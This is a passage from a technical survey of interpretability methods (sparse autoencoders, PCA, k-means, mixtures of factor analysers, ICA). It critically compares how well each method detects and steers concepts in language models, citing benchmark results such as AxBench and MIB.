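| PCA | Uses the first component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
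| Linear probe | Uses the probe's weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The scores are averages over the four layers. For detection, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Using labels to choose SAE latents raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. Detection results like those in the previous section therefore can't replace a steering test.

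Difference-in-means steered better than SAEs, but both methods were weak. Difference-in-means won 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half. Its lead nearly disappeared in layer 31 of the larger model, where it scored 0.158, SAEs scored 0.140, and prompting scored 1.07.

The PCA result is weak evidence about PCA as a decomposition, because Wu and colleagues fitted PCA to the positive examples alone and kept one component. Those examples all contain the concept, so their largest variation may well come from something else, such as the subject of the instruction. An ordinary PCA of a model's activations gives thousands of components, and AxBench did not search them for one that steers the model.

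The SAE result has a different weakness. If a latent's description is wrong, the SAE is tested on a concept the latent does not represent. Difference-in-means doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote its training examples from the same description that the judge uses. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' low score.

### Keeping only latents with a strong effect

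Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with output scores below 0.1. The average SAE score rose from AxBench's 0.191 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 in layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement.

However, much of the improvement was there before any filtering. Their unfiltered SAEs already scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31, and the filter added about 0.25 and 0.08 respectively. They also used a different judge from AxBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew their own sample of instructions. Finally, they averaged each rating over the answers before taking the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower result than scoring each answer first, as AxBench does. For example, if one answer is rated 2, 2, 0 and another 0, 2, 2, scoring each answer first gives 0 for both, while averaging first gives ratings of 1, 2 and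 1, and a score of 1.2.

The filter also removes a concept whenever it removes a latent, but the difference-in-means and LoRA scores that Arad and colleagues use for comparison still cover all the concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier, perhaps because they correspond to particular words, the other methods would do better on them too. The filter may also discard latents that matter for safety. For example, a latent for deception could change what a model claims without promoting any fixed list of 20 tokens.

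### Labelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs steer much better than AxBench suggests if the latents are well chosen and well labelled. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They used posts from 11 forums and SAEs with about 131,000 latents on two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The procedure is as follows:

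1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which each latent fires.
2. Count the latent as predicting a tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and try thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Score each pair of latent and tag with a calibrated F1, using the best threshold.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best remaining pairs.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flagged posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts are flagged). It depends on how common a tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The calibrated version gives the F1 that the latent would have if the tag were on a fixed share π₀ of posts:

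2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π₀)/π₀)

Here t is the share of tagged posts that the latent flags, and f is the share of untagged posts that it flags. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so false alarms get a weight of 999. A latent that flags half the tagged posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.40, while one that flags 90% of the tagged posts and 1% of the others scores 0.15. The score favours latents and thresholds that respond only to posts mainly about the topic, which makes sense because users often leave out tags for side topics. The calibration may not matter much, though, since ordinary F1 also worked well in a later run.

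To steer the model, they clamped each latent at 20 strengths and generated answers to 20 instructions at each strength. They used cross-validation, choosing the strength on some instructions and scoring the latent on others. Wu and colleagues report that AxBench also chose a separate strength for each concept, although the later paper presents this as a change. The actual change was using more instructions, which made the choice less noisy.

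When asked how to say "good evening" in French with an "alcohol" latent clamped, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" latent clamped, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

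On several forums, the average SAE score was close to AxBench's LoRA scores of about 0.6 and far above AxBench's SAE scores. Prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, but the improvement extended beyond those.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

As far as Jørgensen and Hansen's controls can show, most of the improvement over AxBench came from how they selected and labelled the latents. When they tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were roughly those of AxBench, so the clamping and the finer tuning of strength explain little. Removing the output-score filter lowered scores only modestly, and less sparse SAEs did about as well. The selected latents also scored higher than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so choosing latents with labelled data helped even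 without the new labels.

This seems to conflict with AxBench, where using labels to choose latents didn't improve steering. The results probably differ because AxBench fixed the concepts and used labels only to choose the latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts too by keeping the best 50 pairs. Their test therefore covers concepts that the SAE represents especially well. This is a reasonable way to show that some latents have strong and predictable effects, but it doesn't show that the SAE has such a latent for a particular concept, such as refusal.

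The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with the tags, so LoRA and difference-in-means might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because switching to tags brought SAE steering from well behind prompting to almost level with it on the concept rating. This is good evidence that the tags describe what the latents do, but it doesn't show that the latents steer better than a difference-in-means direction, which Jørgensen and Hansen could have computed from the same tagged posts.

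Their attempt to steer Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs failed, so the result may depend on the model or its SAEs. The judge can also be wrong. It gave a concept score of 0 when a "Spain" latent made the model write its code comments in Spanish.

AxBench probably underestimated what the best SAE latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and that claim needs a test in which the baselines get the same concepts and labels.

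### Comparisons on the same tasks

Liu, Wang and Zou came closer to such a test in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). They used the same contrasting examples to compute a difference-in-means direction, train a probe and choose SAE latents. Their SAE vectors combine many latents, weighted by average activation. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs on two of their tasks, controlling sentiment and reducing toxicity.

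| Method | Llama 2 7B, sentiment | Llama 2 7B, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference-in-means | 45.0 | 67.9 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe | 47.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE, by mean activation | 59.7 | 80.8 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| SAE, by firing frequency | 47.4 | 73.1 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| SAE, by both | 45.1 | 72.3 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
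| SAE, by mutual information | 65.6 | 76.6 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

The SAE vectors match or beat difference-in-means in every column, a more favorable result for SAEs than AxBench's. On a third task, involving conflicts between sources of knowledge, they do better than difference-in-means on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma.

The rule for choosing latents mattered as much as the choice between an SAE and difference-in-means. On Llama's sentiment task, four rules applied to the same SAE gave scores from 45.1 to 65.6. Mutual information, which measures how much information a latent's activity gives about the behaviour, was the best rule there and the worst on Gemma's sentiment task. The rankings also include latents with no obvious relevance. For reducing toxicity in Gemma, the top latent by mean activation is described as relating to creativity in art and design, and the third to medical test results.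 When Liu and colleagues replaced half of the top 100 latents with random picks from slightly lower in the ranking, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

Single latents gave more mixed results. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared them with the mean difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction. The mean difference made Gemma 2 9B write JSON, a structured data format, 98% of the time, while the best latent did so 44% of the time. For lowercase text the figures were 96% and 92%, and for uppercase text 66% and 82%. The latents' descriptions were a poor guide to these effects. The two lowercase latents seemed to be about things like audio and punctuation, and the uppercase latent was about rules in user agreements.

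Xie also tried to make the models solve maths problems step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, steering with the mean difference raised the 9B model's accuracy from 22% to 59%, and steering with a single latent raised it to 52%. The latent did better on another problem set, with 71% against 56%. However, starting the answer with just the word "First" (58%) or "to" (52%) worked about as well as either method on GSM8K, so the steering may have done little more than change the opening of the answer. Xie also used different strengths for the two methods and, in the maths tests, reduced the strength as the answer went on, so the gaps between the methods partly reflect these settings.

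### Side effects

Steering can also have unintended effects. AxBench measures some of these with its instruction and fluency ratings, and found that stronger steering steadily lowers the instruction rating for every method. But an answer can be fluent and on topic even if the model has become less accurate or less careful about something else.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether such effects are predictable before anyone steers. The study covers 300 latents in each of four models and measures two properties:

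- **Stability** is how consistently a latent pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction across contexts. It is the average absolute cosine between the change in one context and the average change.
- **Collateral spread** is the number of latents in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores.

Duan predicted these from properties measured without steering, such as how similar a latent's decoder vector is to those of other latents, how often it fires together with others, and how strongly it points towards particular output tokens. Duan then used the predictions to sort new latents into "clean" and "messy" groups, and steered both groups on new text.

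| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

In the two larger models, even the "clean" latents had low stability, so the same latent often pushed the output in quite different directions in different contexts. The best predictor also varied between models, so a researcher would have to steer a few hundred latents in a new model before they could screen the rest.

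The groups had only 25 to 32 latents each, and Duan steered only the last token, mostly at a strength of 1. Stronger steering that visibly changes the text could have different side effects. The study can help choose among latents that already steer towards the right concept, but a latent can have few side effects because it does nothing of interest.

### Holding labels, selection and strength equal

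A steering score depends on the quality of a method's directions, its labels, the rule for selecting components and the tuning of steering strength. Changing any of the last three can affect the score as much as replacing the decomposition. This applies to every comparison that follows, including steering with mixtures of factor analysers (clusters that each have their own local directions), semi-NMF and refusal directions.

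To compare the directions themselves, a researcher should fix the list of concepts before looking at any dictionary. Each method then has to produce a direction for every concept, and lacking a good component for a concept counts against the method. If a filter removes concepts, the researcher should rescore all methods on the ones that remain.

The controls described earlier for detection, such as random directions, supervised baselines and held-out data, also apply to steering. Every method should get the same labels and the same selection rule. If an SAE's latents go through an output-score filter or a short steering trial, so should the components of PCA, ICA and semi-NMF. PCA and ICA components have arbitrary signs, so a fair test requires steering in both directions and counting this as two attempts.

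Steering strengths are easier to compare if all directions are scaled to length one and α is expressed as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Otherwise, the same range of values may be far too weak for one method and too strong for another. Each method should have the same number of strengths to try and the same instructions for choosing among them. The methods should also use the same operation, since this choice can affect the score. In AxBench, adding an SAE direction scored 0.165 on average, while clamping the latent scored 0.088.

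Evaluations should report the three ratings separately as well as combined, ideally as a curve showing how strongly the concept appears in each method's output at a given instruction rating. This distinguishes a method with a good direction but a badly chosen strength from one with a bad direction.

Testing every combination of the choices measures more directly what each contributes. For example, a researcher can test random and selected latents, each with old and new labels, and run difference-in-means on the same four sets of concepts. If difference-in-means improves as much as the SAE when the concepts change, the concepts became easier. If only the SAE improves, the selection found better latents.

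## Fitting principal components, clusters and mixtures of local factors

PCA summarises activations by the directions along which they vary most, and k-means groups them into clusters. A mixture of factor analysers combines the two ideas by giving each cluster its own directions.

### Principal component analysis

PCA has only one setting, the number of components to keep. The procedure is as follows:

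1. Collect n activations from one layer and subtract their mean from each.
2. Put the centred activations in the columns of a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The variance along column i is σᵢ²/n, where σᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ.
3. Score each token on a component by taking the dot product of its centred activation with that column.
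4. Read the texts with the highest scores and the texts with the lowest.

With millions of tokens, it's easier to add up the d-by-d covariance matrix in batches and compute its eigenvectors, which are the principal components. For Llama 3.1 8B, this matrix has about 17 million entries, however many tokens go into it.

Step 4 covers both ends because the sign of a component is arbitrary and each end can have its own meaning. A component might run from code at one end to dialogue at the other, with ordinary prose in between. A score of zero means the token is average on this component, not that a feature is absent.

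Whether PCA finds a particular feature depends on how much variance the feature causes. Suppose a feature is present on a share p of the tokens and shifts their activations by a vector Δ. It then adds a variance of

p(1 − p)‖Δ‖²

along the direction of Δ. Say the shift has length 6, and the strongest unrelated direction, perpendicular to it, has a variance of 5. If half the tokens have the feature, it adds a variance of 9 and becomes the first component. If 1% have it, it adds only 0.36, and dozens or hundreds of unrelated directions may rank above it. In this example, the feature overtakes the strongest unrelated direction once more than one token in six has it.

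PCA also merges features that occur together. If two features have perpendicular directions u and v, equal variances scaled to 1, and a correlation of ρ between their strengths, their covariance matrix in these coordinates has ones on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 puts both components at 45 degrees to both features. If harmful intent and violent vocabulary were two such features, PCA would return one component for their sum and another for their difference.

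A researcher can make PCA more likely to find a contrast by choosing data in which that contrast dominates. Almost no tokens in ordinary web text belong to harmful requests, but in a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the harmful fraction p is one half. Matching the two halves in topic, length and style also helps, because it reduces unrelated variance. Researchers have used this approach with true and false statements and with harmful prompts.

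If each column of X is the activation on a harmful prompt minus the activation on its harmless counterpart, the mean of the columns is the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and centring in step 1 removes it. Flipping the sign of a random half of the columns before centring prevents this. PCA fitted only to examples that contain the concept, as in AxBench, has the same problem, because centring removes whatever those examples share.

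Building a balanced set usually requires labels, which can also be used to compute a difference-in-means direction. PCA can still be useful because it shows whether the contrast is the largest source of variation and what the other large sources are. It also doesn't need a label for every example, as long as both kinds are common in the data. Barez and colleagues recommend PCA mainly for small-scale work and as a baseline, which is consistent with its weakness on rare features.

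### Clusters as a dictionary with one active component

K-means starts with k centres, often chosen from the data. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. As a dictionary, k-means represents each activation with a single component (an L0 of 1) at a fixed strength.

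The variance formula explains which features k-means separates. Splitting a cluster by whether a feature is present reduces the squared error by p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² per token, where p is now the fraction of the cluster's tokens with the feature. A feature that is rare overall can be common in one cluster, as requests for synthesis routes might be among chemistry questions. K-means can therefore separate a feature that PCA misses, if it has enough clusters to isolate the relevant topic first.

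However, k-means needs a separate cluster for each combination of features, as in the triangle example, so it may split one feature across many clusters by topic. If it splits harmful intent this way, no single cluster will contain all harmful requests, and there may be one cluster for weapons and another for fraud, for example.

SAEs with very few active latents behave much like clustering methods. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses such an SAE to sort the sentences in models' reasoning into types. It gives a TopK SAE a small dictionary, so that the number of latents sets the number of types, and describes the result as effectively a subspace clustering method.

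Both PCA and k-means score single tokens, but a label such as "harmful request" applies to a whole text. Averaging over the text can hide a signal that only a few tokens carry. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues tested this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), using linear classifiers trained on activations from Llama 3.2 11B. On three text datasets, detection from only the highest-scoring tokens, rather than from the average token, raised the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.64, from 0.52 to 0.70 and from 0.28 to 0.45. This suggests recording the highest and lowest PCA scores in each text as well as the mean, and, for k-means, whether any token falls in the cluster.

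### Why explained variance is weak evidence

Researchers often judge a decomposition by its explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

which is 0 if the reconstruction x̂ is no better than the mean activation and 1 if it is perfect. SAEs usually score well on this measure, which may seem to show that activations really are sums of sparse features.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, tested whether clustering could explain activations as well as SAEs do. He fitted k-means to the 512-dimensional activations of two layers of Pythia-70M, using as many clusters as the public SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). The clusters explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Many of the SAEs explained 90% or more, but they used many active latents per token. PCA followed by clustering, which also uses more than one component per token, roughly matched vanilla SAEs.

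Heimersheim originally made the stronger claim that clusters explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched them. Other researchers questioned the numbers, and he turned out to have used a different definition of explained variance from the one used for the SAE scores. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, which made little difference. He concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs. In a separate test on GPT-2, 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

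It may seem surprising that a single active component can explain so much, but this doesn't require the data to form clusters. For a Gaussian cloud spread evenly over r dimensions, a standard result of information theory limits the variance that k clusters can explain to

1 − k^(−2/r)

With 16,384 clusters, the limit is under 4% for 512 dimensions but 86% for ten. Heimersheim's result therefore shows that the variance in these activations is concentrated either in a few directions or in clumps, but it doesn't show which, and neither implies that the clusters are meaningful. He also got 70 to 85% on random data in a quick check that he had not verified. By the formula above, that is possible only if the random data had concentrated variance too.

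Explained variance can also be high when an SAE has missed nearly all the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

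When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance. This mismatch between features recovered and variance explained is a serious problem for safety work, where the interesting features are likely to be rare. A feature present on one token in 100,000 contributes so little variance that missing it would hardly change the fraction of variance explained.

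### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply a method from the 1990s to language models. A mixture of factor analysers treats activation space as a set of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. It assumes that every activation arises as follows:

1. Choose a region k with probability πₖ.
2. Draw R numbers, called factors, from a standard normal distribution and collect them in a vector z.
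3. Compute x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, or centroid, and the R columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are its local directions. The noise ε is independent for each coordinate, and its variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. The activations in region k therefore have the covariance matrix

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

A full covariance matrix for Llama 3.1 8B would have 8.4 million free entries per region, while ten factors require about 41,000 loadings.

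Shafran and colleagues set the initial centroids by running k-means on a sample of 4 million activations. They then adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to make the training activations as probable as possible. Mixtures that started from random values took longer to converge, fit worse and ended with centroids closer together.

To assign an activation to regions, the method computes responsibilities. The responsibility of region k is the probability that the activation came from it:

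Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N is the Gaussian density. The calculation takes account of each region's shape, unlike k-means, which uses only distance to the centre. Suppose two equally common regions lie on a line. Region A has its centre at 0 and a variance of 1, all of it noise. Region B has its centre at 6 and one factor that raises its variance to 16. An activation at 2.5 is closer to A's centre, and k-means would assign it to A. The mixture gives B a responsibility of 0.80, because points 3.5 away from the centre are common in B, while points 2.5 away are rare in A.

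The method then estimates the factors within each region and rebuilds the activation from the centroids and local offsets, weighted by responsibility. In practice one region usually dominates, so the reconstruction has two parts, a centroid and an offset. Rotating the loadings gives the same covariance matrix, so only the subspace they span is determined, and any single loading that a researcher names is one of many equivalent choices.

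The study includes 12 mixtures, covering two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each was trained on 100 million activations. Every region has a centroid and ten factors, each with its own loading vector, so the largest mixtures contain about 352,000 vectors. This is more than the 65,000 or 131,000 latents in the SAEs they are compared with, although each region uses only 11 vectors.

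Some regions are broad, such as one for film genres, while others are narrow and contain a single word in different contexts. A region for the word "National" has local directions that separate sports leagues, government committees and registers of historic places. Related regions tend to be neighbours. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared one with all three. A search for harmful requests should therefore cover groups of neighbouring regions rather than a single region.

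### Locating variables in the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. In one task, which uses simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA), the variable is the position of the right answer. Suppose the right answer to one question is the first option, with the options labelled A to D. In a second question it is the third option, with different labels. The test copies the chosen components from the model's activation on the second question into its activation on the first. If these components hold only the position, the model should now answer C to the first question. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the expected answer.

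The RAVEL tasks, which SAEBench also includes, do the same with a city's continent, country and language. Half the prompts test an attribute that the swap should not change. Copying the whole activation scores poorly because it changes every attribute.

PCA and SAEs find their components without labels, but a mask trained with labels selects which components to swap. The benchmark therefore measures whether a dictionary contains the variable in a separable form, not whether an analyst would have discovered it. Shafran and colleagues ran the mixture on these tasks and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark. The table's whole-activation scores come directly from Mueller and colleagues.

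| Model and variable | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Raw coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer position | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
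| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Each score is for the method's best layer. The "raw coordinates" column gives scores for applying the mask to the activation's own coordinates. DAS (distributed alignment search) uses labels to learn the directions themselves.

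The mixture beats the SAE in every row and PCA in all but one. PCA and SAEs do about equally well overall, and for country and language they barely improve on swapping the whole activation. PCA clearly beats SAEs on answer position. It also does so on a set of school science questions in the benchmark, scoring 81 on Gemma and 83 on Llama, compared with 70 and 67 for SAEs.

The MCQA scores come from a task with only 110 training and 50 validation questions (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). After centring, 110 activations determine at most 109 principal components, although Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this is why PCA did badly on MCQA when they averaged over layers. The mixtures for this task had 100 or 250 regions, so the larger ones had more regions than there were training questions.

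Shafran and colleagues also tried four combinations of size and rank, and reported the best one on the validation questions. With 50 questions, each in a few variants, the standard error of a score near 80 is roughly 3 to 6 points. The mixture's leads on Gemma of 2.3 points over PCA and about 3 points over swapping the whole activation are therefore too small to distinguish from noise. Its 15-point lead over the SAE is more convincing, but the comparison isn't equal, because they fitted these mixtures to the benchmark's own training data and compared them with SAEs trained on general text.

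The RAVEL results rest on much more data, but it isn't clear that the mixture's regions are responsible for them. Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyser, which has one centroid and one set of directions for all activations, and it matched the mixture's RAVEL scores. The gain over PCA on these tasks must therefore come from something else, perhaps the noise term, the small number of factors or the modified mask they used. On MCQA the single factor analyser scored only 35 on both models, so regions seem to matter there.

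A further test restricted the mask to the centroids. The RAVEL scores on Gemma stayed the same, while the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. Shafran and colleagues conclude that RAVEL's variables depend mainly on region. But the single factor analyser did equally well with no regions to choose from, so the same information must also be available as ordinary directions.

The mixture's score for continent on Llama is already 80 in the first layer, near its best of 82. The token embeddings may group cities by continent, but the mixture's assignment step might also do some of the sorting. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues raise a similar concern that non-linear methods trained with labels, which scored up to 89 for continent on Llama, may be flexible enough to find variables that the model doesn't contain. The concern applies less to a mixture, which is less flexible and learns its regions without labels,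 but fitting one to a model with random weights would be a useful check.

### Do the labels and the two-part decomposition favour the mixture?

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition people can interpret. For 50 activations per method, they judged whether each part of the reconstruction was interpretable, then divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. The mixture scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

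This gap probably overstates the mixture's advantage, because the two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its description on Neuronpedia related to the token's context, so a good latent with a poor description failed. Students judged the mixture's local offset without a description, by checking whether the ten activations nearest to it within the region shared a concept that the ten farthest lacked. That test was probably easier to pass, since nearby activations in any reasonable space are likely to have something in common.

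The measure also favours methods with few parts. Suppose an SAE uses 40 latents of equal length for a token in a text about chess, and 12 of them clearly relate to the context, giving a score of 0.30. K-means would describe the same activation with one cluster and score 1 if the cluster had any recognisable theme, although it reconstructs activations less accurately and leaves out most of the detail. If the activations aren't centred first, every centroid also includes the overall mean. In the mixture, this mean adds to the length that counts as interpretable, whereas an SAE can store it in its offset, which the measure ignores.

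A fairer test would use new descriptions for both methods, written from the same kind of examples and assessed by the same judges. It could also compare an SAE's reconstruction with the mixture's at the same number of parts. The result does support the more modest conclusion that a mixture gives an analyst fewer things to read per token, and that most of them make sense.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues move the activation towards a centroid:

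h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

The centroid is a location in activation space, so it is not added as a direction. In a trial on Gemma, adding it cut the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. SAE latents scored slightly higher with addition (0.195) than with the formula used for centroids (0.177), so each method used the operation that scored higher for it.

In the main test, 250 random centroids or latents per setting were used to steer continuations of the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for concept and fluency. The mixture's median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and, on average, about a third higher on Llama, with layer 8 as an exception. Using more regions did not help. The mixture also beat difference-in-means in most settings, but prompting and a trained steering direction did better than all three.

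Labels affect this comparison too. Each centroid's target was a new description of its most typical texts, while the SAE latents again had their Neuronpedia descriptions. The difference-in-means directions also had the SAE descriptions as targets, so they were tested on producing the SAE's concepts rather than the mixture's. Jørgensen and Hansen's results show how much SAE scores can rise with better labels, which may also explain part of the mixture's lead.

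The test also leaves out AxBench's instruction rating, and this omission particularly helps centroid steering. With α at 0.5, the formula removes half of the original activation, including information about the prompt, but the prompt "I think that" contains very little information. Even so, the mixture's fluency was usually lower than the SAEs', for example 0.84 to 0.87 against 0.97 in Gemma's earlier layer. Making a model refuse a particular request and explain why requires a method that preserves the information about that request.

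### Signs of a bad fit

All these methods can score well overall while describing something trivial, often because a few activations are unusually long. In many models the first token's activation is far longer than the rest. If texts have 128 tokens, and the first token's activation lies 50 times as far from the others as they typically lie from their own mean, that one token accounts for about 95% of the total variance. PCA's first component will then separate first tokens from all others, and any method that reconstructs first tokens well will appear to explain nearly everything.

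Long activations may also explain an odd result in Shafran and colleagues' reconstruction test. They write that SAEs had lower error than the mixtures in every setting, but their results for layer 8 of Llama show the opposite. The SAE's error there was 0.023, while k-means with only 1,000 clusters reached 0.007. To check whether length is affecting the components, a researcher can correlate each component's scores with activation length, then refit without the first token or with all activations scaled to the same length. A component that disappears after the refit probably reflected length.

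Token position can cause a similar error. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, their last tokens come later, and a component that tracks position will separate the two groups. Correlating the component's scores with token position reveals this, and matching the prompts for length prevents it.

Clusters may also follow single tokens rather than meanings. A simple check is to compute the most common token's share of each cluster. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemma's regions became narrower as their number grew, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. Token clusters can get high interpretability scores for the same reason as the single-word latents Heap and colleagues found in random networks. A cluster for the word "kill" would include many violent requests but also questions about how to kill a stuck computer process. Test sets should contain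 the same words in harmful and harmless requests. For a mixture, it is also worth checking whether the local directions separate the two uses.

Mixtures also handle unfamiliar text poorly. Responsibilities always add up to one, so an activation far from every region still gets assigned to one, often with high confidence. A new type of attack on a model's safety training could produce such activations. Their total density under the mixture, p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ), would be unusually low, so a monitor should record the density along with the region.

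## Fitting independent component analysis

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so rare features rank low. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for directions along which the scores are as far as possible from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, regardless of how much they vary.

### Why a selective direction looks non-Gaussian

Most directions in activation space combine small contributions from many features. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is roughly Gaussian, so token scores along such a direction are roughly Gaussian too. If a direction instead matches one rare feature, most tokens score near zero and a few score far from it.

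Excess kurtosis measures this difference. It equals E[y⁴] − 3, where y is the score scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian and large when a few tokens have extreme scores. Take the feature from the PCA example, which is present on a share p of the tokens and shifts their activations by a vector Δ. If everything else along that direction is Gaussian with variance s², the excess kurtosis is

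‖Δ‖⁴ q(1 − 6q) / (‖Δ‖² q + s²)²

where q = p(1 − p). The table uses a shift of length 6 and s² = 1.

| Share of tokens with the feature | Variance the feature adds | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | −1.6 |
| 21% | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.036 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.0036 | 0.13 |

A feature present in 1% of the text adds little variance but has high kurtosis, so ICA may find it when PCA would miss it. If harmful requests make up only 0.01% of the text, variance and kurtosis both give weak signals, and ICA will probably miss them too.

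ICA can also use negative kurtosis, which occurs when the scores form two humps, as they do in a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests. A feature that is active on about 21% of the activations is hard to find this way, because the humps lower kurtosis and the tail raises it, leaving it near zero. The measure that ICA usually uses in place of kurtosis has a similar problem at about 23%. A set in which about one in five requests is harmful is therefore a poor choice for ICA.

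### FastICA step by step

A standard illustration of ICA is two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the aim is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. In matrix form, the recordings are x = As, where s holds the voices and A holds the unknown mixing weights. For a language model, x is an activation, s holds the strengths of the features, and the columns of A are the features' directions.

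The usual algorithm is FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe as follows:

1. Subtract the mean activation.
2. Whiten the activations. Write their covariance matrix as EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal components and D holds their variances, and replace each centred activation x with x̃ = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx. The variance is now 1 in every direction.
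3. Choose a random vector w of length one for each component.
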